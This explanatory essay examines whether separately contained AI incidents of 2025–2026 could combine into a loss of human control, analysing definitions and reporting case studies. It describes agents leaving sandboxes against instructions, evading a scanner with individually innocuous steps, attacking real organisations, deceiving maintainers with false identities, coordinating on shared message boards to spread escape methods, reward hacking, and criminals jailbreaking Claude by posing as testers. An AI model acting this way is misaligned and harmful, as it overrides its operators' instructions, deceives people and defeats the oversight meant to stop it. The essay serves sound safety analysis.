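# Could separately contained AI incidents combine into a loss of human control?

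## The argument that contained incidents could combine

In AI safety, loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that most writing on the subject describes a takeover by a capable system with goals of its own. Four developments in 2025 and 2026 have drawn attention to a different route, in which smaller parts that already exist combine.

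AI systems worked on research mathematics for days without human help. IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* reported that models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems, although their developers had meant to keep them in a sandbox, a computer environment isolated from the outside world. Agents, AI models that can use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human help, attacked sites on the open internet, including a German wiki and an Australian government healthcare site listed in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its model Claude for an espionage campaign.

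The harmful events on this list were contained incidents, meaning that an AI system did harm or overstepped its limits but the event ended before it spread widely. A combined failure would be a larger event made of several failures that enable one another, share a cause or happen at the same time. The worry is that incidents like these could combine into a failure that nobody could stop.

### The premises

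Written out in steps, the argument has four premises.

1. Each ingredient has occurred. Case reports can establish this, and audits that compare many incidents can show how common each kind is.
2. Particular barriers ended each harmful event. A barrier is anything that can stop an event from going further, such as a sandbox, a permission, a monitor, a shutdown or a defender. Case reports bear on this as well. So do controlled experiments, in which researchers count how often an agent takes an out-of-scope action (an action on something its operator had not authorised it to touch) and how often it makes a safe stop, giving up or asking a person for help.
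3. Those barriers could fail together. The evidence here comes from probability models and from hazard analysis, the engineer's study of how a system's parts can interact to cause an accident.
4. The joint event would exceed people's ability to stop it. Nobody has observed such an event, so exercises, written scenarios and expert judgement have to serve.

If all four premises hold, a loss of control could grow out of events that people have so far handled one at a time, though someone who accepts every premise may still think the chance is tiny.

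The mathematics harmed no one, but it matters here because it partly fills a gap that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert review published that February, found in the case for worry. According to the review, a loss of control would require AI systems to use several capabilities together and in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. The reviewers judged this to be beyond the systems of the time, partly because agents failed at longer tasks and lost track of their own progress. Days of unaided mathematics weaken that reason considerably but not completely, because no one was changing defences against the system while it worked.

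Long tasks also weaken a barrier. Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, pointed out in an interview for *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that a long-running task can create new risks as it proceeds. A check of the model at the start will miss risks that arise later.

The claim about barriers is weaker than it looks, because an event can end without any barrier having held. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, observes that they stuck to that unambitious goal. If they had pursued a more ambitious one, investigators would have learned more about the remaining defences. Any list of contained incidents also leaves out those that nobody detected, and Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents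 Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do.

Safety engineers call an event that contains part of a possible accident a precursor. They study precursors to estimate how close the full accident came to happening, which depends on which barriers remained and whether they would have held.

### Four ways of combining

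"Combine" covers at least four different things. The examples that open the next four paragraphs are invented.

One incident can enable another. For example, an agent under test at a software firm might escape its sandbox and leave some staff passwords on a public page. The firm stops the test within the hour, but a month later a criminal group could find the page and, with a model's help, use the passwords to enter a hospital's records. Both incidents would look small in a log, and only the passwords would connect them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes a shorter chain, in which a model that can escape its sandbox then copies out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and sets itself up elsewhere on the internet.

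Several barriers can fail together because of a common cause, a weakness they share, so having many barriers is reassuring only to the extent that they are independent. For example, three power companies might buy agents from three vendors that all built on the same underlying model, and each company might also use that model to monitor its agents. If an update leaves the model unable to recognise one kind of error, the agents at all three companies could make that error and the monitors would miss it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models and therefore to share vulnerabilities, biases and ways of failing. Anderson adds that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a particular situation, other copies in that situation are likely to go wrong too. He wants monitors to come from a different family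 of models than the agents they watch.

Incidents can also coincide by chance. For example, a bank, a port and a water company might each discover a misbehaving agent on the same holiday weekend, for unrelated reasons, and all call the same small firm of specialists. The firm could have resolved any one of the incidents by evening, but with three to handle, it doesn't get to the port until Tuesday, and the port's agent keeps rerouting containers until then. None of the agents is especially capable or hostile, which fits the view in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. The wait would be longer if many different agents were interacting, because, as Hammond and colleagues describe, responders then struggle to work out which agent caused a breach, which slows defence and recovery.

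A single system may also have all the abilities that separate incidents revealed, in which case no incidents need to combine. For example, a firm might give a month-long research task to an agent that can work alone for weeks, get past its sandbox, talk an administrator into leaving an account open and keep copies of itself running on rented machines. The abilities can also be spread across several models used together. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which Jones and others tried to get models to write insecure code. Individual models did so less than 3% of the time, but a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few safeguards did so 43% of the time when used together. An evaluator who tested each model alone would have had little reason to worry about the pair.

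The four call for different remedies. Changing every password would have protected the hospital and done nothing for the power companies.

### What counts as a loss of control

Whether the 2026 incidents were already losses of control depends on the definition used, and the main definitions differ in how they treat regaining control.

The *International AI Safety Report* has always included recovery in its definition of loss of control. In the 2025 edition, AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". This left it unclear whether an event would count if recovery were possible but slow and extremely costly. The 2026 edition includes such events by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording and bases its response plan on whether recovery is extremely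 costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase.

The European Union's Code of Practice does not require the loss of control to last. It describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to CSET, the European Commission released the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

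Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applied both definitions to a real case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the Code's definition covers this case, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition does not, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such minor incidents, since the Code lists loss of control among "systemic" risks, which must have a significant impact on the European market. Still, many of the contained incidents would count as losses of control under the literal reading, while the *Report*'s wording excludes events that people ended easily. Part of the public dispute over whether humanity is "losing control" of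 AI is about which definition to use.

Grading events avoids the need for a single threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of the institute's own scale. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees, derived from other people's scenarios. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They placed these on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by preventing further damaging actions by the AI system and by halting whatever it has already set off.

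| Degree | Harm | Can people contain it? | Scenarios, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below about $1.4 billion | Yes, at little or no cost | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent, such as human extinction | No | 4 |

The $1.4 billion figure comes from a threshold that the US government has used for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as losses of control.

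Stix and colleagues lacked separate data on persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for it as for severity. That reduces the two axes to one and leaves no place on the graph for an event that is mild but very hard to end. This weakness matters here because a forgotten copy of an agent, running on a server that nobody checks, is such an event and might later combine with something else. Stix and colleagues do allow that a scenario can cascade from one degree into the next and that some deviations may be early warnings. In their terms, the combination argument is that deviations can add up to a bounded loss of control. Showing that they can add up to a strict loss of control would take a further argument about severity, which the four premises do not supply.

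### The argument in print

Writers have published parts of this argument more often than the whole. In *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse*, Steinhardt (2023) combined two of the parts, misuse (people using AI to cause harm) and misalignment (a system behaving in ways its developers did not intend). He expected some of the largest risks to come from the two together. His example is a cyberattack like North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony, but carried out by an AI system that develops a general drive to infect new targets and copy itself, and so harms far more than the original victim.

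*Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse* gives three grounds for that expectation. First, Microsoft's early chatbot Sydney behaved much worse than GPT-4, which suggests that poor development practice leads to worse behaviour. Second, extreme risks often come from a combination of factors. Third, misalignment is probably solvable with enough work, so the danger shifts towards people who do not do that work. The second is an intuition, as Steinhardt acknowledges. The third is stronger because it explains why the two failures would occur together: someone who uses AI for an attack is also likely to skip the precautions that would keep the system under control.

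Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than forty researchers, argued that safety problems tolerable in one agent could compound across many, and that correlated failures could lead to an eventual loss of control. They acknowledged having little evidence for the most dramatic version, in which a group of agents acquires goals that no member has. In February 2025 they knew of no example among advanced agents.

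Eighteen months later Anderson, who works at the foundation that published their report, compared three incidents and concluded that several of the report's threats had come true. His central lesson is that safety often fails to carry over from single agents to groups, so a group may be uncontrollable even if each agent in it is controllable. He covers escape, action on the internet and espionage, which are most of the threats on the list. But he also notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Switching off monitoring is not the kind of failure the argument requires, although the decision to do so might well be a weakness that other laboratories share.

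The combination argument often gets mixed up with the argument that AI systems will become more dangerous as they get smarter. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, concedes that the incidents did no significant damage but expects smarter systems to do much more, and thinks that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, likewise treats the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one trend of systems getting smarter. This argument doesn't depend on incidents affecting one another. The combination argument, at least for common causes and overload, would still hold if the systems stopped improving.

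Critics have mostly disputed the claims about growth and objected to the language of rogue machines. At the conference where Hinton spoke, Fei-Fei Li of World Labs asked for "science, not science fiction". Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor's co-written essay, which The Indian Express summarised in September 2026, concedes that companies have applied basic controls less well than the two computer scientists had expected and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. But Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not accept that people are losing control. They argue that the agents were still working on tasks people had given them, that humans could intervene, and that there is little evidence that the agents have persistent goals of their own.

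This is a strong reply to anyone who says that a hostile system is already loose. It is a much weaker reply to the example of the port that waits until Tuesday, where no system has goals of its own and people intervene too late. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, blames flawed evaluations rather than rogue models. IBTimes UK's reporting partly supports him, since it traced the Anthropic and Meta incidents to mistakes in how people had set up the tests. But an investigator looking for a common cause would also want to know that two companies made similar mistakes within weeks of each other.

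The two sides would need different evidence to change their minds. According to The Indian Express, evidence for the stronger claim that AI is slipping from human control would be agents that pursue their own goals, resist attempts to stop them or repeatedly break through the controls around them. The combination argument could be supported without any such agents, but it needs a real event in which one weakness disabled several barriers, or in which one incident left behind something the next one required.

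## Case reports of the incidents and what stopped each one

In July 2026, agents in a British government test found and used accounts that another agent had left on a public website. This is a small example of one incident contributing to another, and the case reports from 2025 and 2026 contain a few more. The reports give less reason to trust the barriers than the word "contained" implies. In several cases, nobody noticed anything for weeks or months, and the event was over before anyone could have stopped it.

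### A model built for long problems

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Paul Erdős had conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart, among n points on a plane, grows barely faster than n, but the disproof means that some arrangements contain more such pairs than he thought possible. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and its staff also tried it on other work.

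OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the result.

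Earlier models had found no way past the sandbox and had stopped safely. Some of the safety of earlier agents therefore came from their lack of persistence. Nobody designed this safeguard, and it weakens as models get better at long tasks. Persistence is the first thing that a model able to work unaided on mathematics for days adds to a possible chain of failures, because it can try many ways around a restriction just as it can try many approaches to a proof.

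OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leaked training method was harmless. Still, one company's agent had released it against instructions, another company's model had built on it, and closing the post could not reverse that.

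On a different task, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. An automated scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then got past the scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, and it wrote in its reasoning that the steps were meant to do this. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions is not enough for an agent that works for days, because actions that look acceptable individually can be harmful in sequence.

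OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can halt it. Staff then replayed some of the earlier episodes. OpenAI reports, without giving a number, that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end, but it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

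AI models with mathematical ability could also weaken security directly by finding flaws in encryption. Encryption protects passwords, software updates and responders' messages to each other, so one flaw in a widely used scheme could cause failures in a very large number of systems. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results found by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and three support the security of some lattice systems.

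The attack needs a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards built on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant encryption. This work has not broken any barrier. Defenders learned of the attack early because Anthropic published it. A criminal group with a comparable model would have had little reason to do so.

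### Four attacks during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. All were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which a model must break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the test environment, so no model had to break out of the environment to reach the internet.

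In the first incident, Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In four runs it broke in, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. A later assessment by Anthropic adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but did not stop in any of them for that reason. The July report mentions no barrier that ended these runs early.

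In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner for checking new packages for malware. The model collected credentials from the scanner and used them to enter the company's database. Removing the package prevented further downloads from PyPI, but it came too late to protect that company.

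In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the machine as unrelated to the exercise. This was the clearest case of a model stopping on its own, although it had already broken in. When Anthropic later reran the model from several points in the transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

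A fourth incident came to light in August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after finding that it could not abort its task. Anthropic has not yet investigated the case in depth, but it matters for test design because an agent can stop safely only if it has been given a way to stop.

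All four incidents went undetected until Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next. The earliest of these dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

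The first review covered 141,006 runs and found attacks in six, or about one in 23,500. That rate is weak evidence of how an agent behaves once it has an open connection and cannot reach its target, because the great majority of the runs may never have presented that situation. The first search also missed the transcripts that held the January case. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe or worse. The larger scan is much better evidence that the list is complete, at least for Anthropic.

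Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had kept writing that the targets were simulated. In a later assessment, it withdrew that view and said it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. The evidence comes from reruns in which researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the fault as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, though it found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

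The same fault can defeat more than one barrier. In a retest, Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. One kind, which examines a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had wrongly reasoned that the environment was simulated, and this reasoning defeated both its own restraint and the monitor. Monitors that block actions as they occur caught the behaviour reliably.

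### False identities in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so they could download tools while trying to break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

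Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about one in five), one in 35 of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, and none of the other five models' runs. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so the share of runs is a better way to compare the models than the number of actions.

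In that effort the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and it deceived people without being told to. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files to real people, trying to get them or their AI tools to run the files.

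The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. The agent had also started using an anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub, and that traffic set off an alert at AISI on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July, so detection took up to three days. AISI found no resulting harm.

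One agent had also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. The combination argument depends on this kind of link, and here it formed without any person arranging it. The link was weak, though, because all the agents were doing the same exercise for the same operator, so one team could shut them all down in an hour. No single team could have done that if the agents had belonged to different companies.

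AISI's own mistakes contributed to the incident. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the test in real time. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI concedes that several cases were close calls in which safety depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A volunteer can examine one odd request carefully, but the incident doesn't show how well the same volunteer would handle fifty.

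### The Medicare statistics portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had told an internal agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Nobody had asked it to attack anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way in that needed no account or password.

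According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal's blocks were a clear refusal to the agent. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

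Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government stopped the breach, because neither knew about it at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The company told Services Australia only on 10 September and blamed the delay on "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff opened it about a day and a half later. Another week passed before the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard. Albanese said that investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

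If separate incidents can combine, the delay is more worrying than the harm. Services Australia did not know about the weakness and so could not repair it, which left the portal open for twelve weeks to anyone else who found it. OpenAI knew about the weakness for at least the last four of those weeks. There is no sign that anybody else used it.

### Espionage and extortion

Criminals and spies use AI agents to attack victims deliberately, so the relevant limits are the model's training against harmful requests, the developer's monitoring and the victim's defences. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company calls GTG-1002, and considers sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic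 confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The operators got past Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. They also split the work into pieces that each looked legitimate alone. OpenAI found the same weakness in its own checks on single actions, but here people exploited it on purpose. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

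People still chose the campaign's targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. They also had to check Claude's claims, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that did not work. Claude's unreliability slowed the attackers, much as a lack of persistence had held back OpenAI's earlier models. Developers are working hard to fix both weaknesses.

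Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts and warned victims and authorities. The report gives no start date, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took. It also mentions evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term operations. The bans ended Claude's part in the campaign, but the spying may have continued.

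Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes the same way of working among criminals and lone individuals. Anthropic suspects that people involved in some of the largest thefts belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. In one breach of a software provider, AI agents did nearly all the work and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. Across the report's cyber cases, people mostly chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken.

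The attackers used some of these thefts to carry out further attacks. They stole their victims' keys to paid AI services, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under the owner's name, which made it harder to trace. Unlike in the British test, people directed the process.

A different group switched from targeting hotel booking sites to targeting AI companies. It broke into an AI vendor's automated test environment, took the keys it found there and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was to get an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. If it had reached one through a testing partner, it might have obtained a model with its filters off, like those that misbehaved in the tests at Anthropic and AISI. This attack came closest to linking the criminal cases with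 the testing accidents.

The best-documented case of largely autonomous crime in 2026 is a ransomware attack from late June. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) logs the attack to the second. Clark directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, which named the attacker JADEPUFFER. An AI agent sent more than 600 sets of commands, moved from a first server to the intended victim's database, and encrypted 1,342 configuration records. When a login failed, the agent diagnosed the fault and was running a fix within 31 seconds.

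The agent also deleted whole databases. It created an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim cannot recover the records even by paying a ransom. Clark doesn't mention anyone interrupting the attack.

Clark calls the operation the first documented ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish. He qualified this in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, explaining that a person had chosen the victim, set up the operation and supplied its servers. The agent also started with a working login for the victim's database. Clark does not know where it came from, but CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. If so, this attack, too, depended on a previous one.

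### Were the incidents artefacts of testing?

O'Brien's objection about flawed evaluations applies to much of this evidence. The open connection in Anthropic's tests was a mistake. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that the British agents did not break out of a sandbox, since AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the models in both sets of tests ran without cyber safeguards by design. The models were also told to attack something, sometimes with no legitimate way to succeed.

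A customer's agent would normally have filters and a more ordinary task. Anthropic's retests suggest that the filters on its released model, Fable 5, would have blocked all three main incidents, and that the separate checks on autonomous actions in its coding product, Claude Code, would have blocked two. AISI has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing.

The conditions in the tests also occur outside them. Deployed agents have internet access because much of what people want from them requires it. The Medicare breach happened in an internal evaluation, but the internet access was deliberate because the assignment was to browse the web. GTG-1002 got past Anthropic's safeguards and used Claude Code on live targets. Ordinary users have also experienced smaller failures. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records complaints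 from several developers that the model had deleted their data without authorisation.

Some organisations outside the laboratories also have models with fewer restrictions. AISI could switch the filters off because it is a trusted testing partner. Anthropic's misuse report lists vendors, evaluators and "trusted access programs" among the routes criminals have used to seek restricted models. None of this shows how many customers have such access or what they do with it, and the reply is weaker if few have it.

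The objection is valid against treating one run in five as the rate at which Mythos 5 would deceive people in everyday use. It is weaker against treating the incidents as precursors, because switching off a filter for a good reason, or two companies each thinking the other had closed a connection, are ordinary ways for a barrier to fail. The objection does not apply to the criminal cases, since no evaluator set those up.

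### The cases compared

The table leaves out the January incident at Anthropic, which the company has not yet examined closely. Detection times run from the start of the activity until the developer or tester noticed it.

| Case | Task | Limit crossed | What ended it | Time to detection | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Train a small language model in few steps | Left its sandbox to post publicly, against instructions | OpenAI closed the post and later paused the model | Not published; OpenAI closed the post "quickly" | None reported, though outsiders kept using the result |
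| Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's test | Find hidden information in a fictional network | Attacked a real company in four runs | No known barrier | Up to three months | User data downloaded, records deleted |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | The same kind of exercise | Published malicious software and entered a security company's systems | PyPI removed the software after an hour; nothing known stopped the intrusion | Up to three months | 15 systems ran the software; one company's credentials and database exposed |
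| Internal model in Anthropic's test | The same kind of exercise | Broke into a company's application | The model stopped by itself | Up to three months | Unauthorised access to one company |
| AISI's test | Break into a simulated network | Deceived and targeted real people | A maintainer refused the code; staff ended all runs within an hour of the alert | Up to three days | None found |
| Medicare portal | Research medical spending | Got around the portal's blocks | Nobody noticed in time to stop it | Almost eight weeks for OpenAI, twelve for the agency | Non-public files read; no sign of access to patient records |
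| GTG-1002 | Spy on about 30 organisations | Claude's training and the victims' defences | Anthropic banned the accounts over ten days | Start date not published | A handful of intrusions, with data stolen |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Steal data for extortion | The victims' defences | Anthropic banned the accounts | Not published; one stolen key worked for three weeks | Data from about 200 organisations in one breach |
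| JADEPUFFER | Extort a company | The victim's defences | Nothing known; the attack ran its course | Not published | Records and databases destroyed |

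## The Hugging Face attack, in which several failures joined

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately attacked Hugging Face together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. The attack is also the best-documented case of failures combining, because two long accounts of it were published on 26 August.

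Two reports describe the attack. OpenAI's technical report covers April to July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

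The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was narrow. They explain that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their material dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text. They could not query the main model involved, and they had so much material that they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. For events before 26 June or after 13 July, the only inside account is OpenAI's.

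### A message board inside OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, many of which have no internet access. Agents often need extra software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a package store, an internal service that could reach the internet. Many of the agents shared one login for the store. OpenAI therefore relied partly on this one service both to keep agents off the internet and to keep them isolated from each other.

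On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package store, failed, and left a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They did not need to break in, because their shared login allowed them to write to the store. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using information other agents had left there.

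The board defeated the isolation between agents. A discovery posted there could also outlast the run in which it was made, so a later agent could start where an earlier one had stopped.

Training also rewarded an agent for exploiting a weakness. The agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a flaw in the set-up and copied the original. The reward made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack, and found that agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. These trends show that a broken task can have effects long after it ends. They come from one run and not a controlled comparison, so they cannot show how much of the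 behaviour in July came from the rewards.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package store. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board and a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

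On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. Responders then found the administrator-level break-in, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the flaw the agents had used and rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the board. The leaders handling the response did not grasp what the board meant, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The human barrier failed here because, although people at OpenAI had seen the important facts, those deciding whether to restart had not connected them.

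### The same habit on public websites

OpenAI agents had also used public websites as message boards. The best-known case is DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents posted 18,000 messages there under 3,700 names over six weeks. They shared test answers and ways to get past sandbox restrictions. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reports further sites. The researchers who found them think these agents were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

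So the wiki was probably not a step towards the attack. It matters because it shows that agents that should have been isolated found a shared place to write in more than one setting, which makes the package store look less like a one-off. Outside researchers brought the wiki episode to light. The programmer Simon Willison quotes them as saying that they began looking for AI agents on the internet in the wake of the Hugging Face attack. The day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

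### Tests without a way out

The tests that resumed on 7 July included ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent was behind most of the later attack.

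Many of the tasks had no known solution. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that in roughly 30 to 40% of tasks, the specified flaw cannot be used to break into the program. If both figures are right, models had sometimes produced correct answers in ways the developers did not intend.

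Either way, the hopeless tasks mattered, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up, and that the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to join the board. The right response to an impossible task would have been to stop safely, but training had taught the model to persist.

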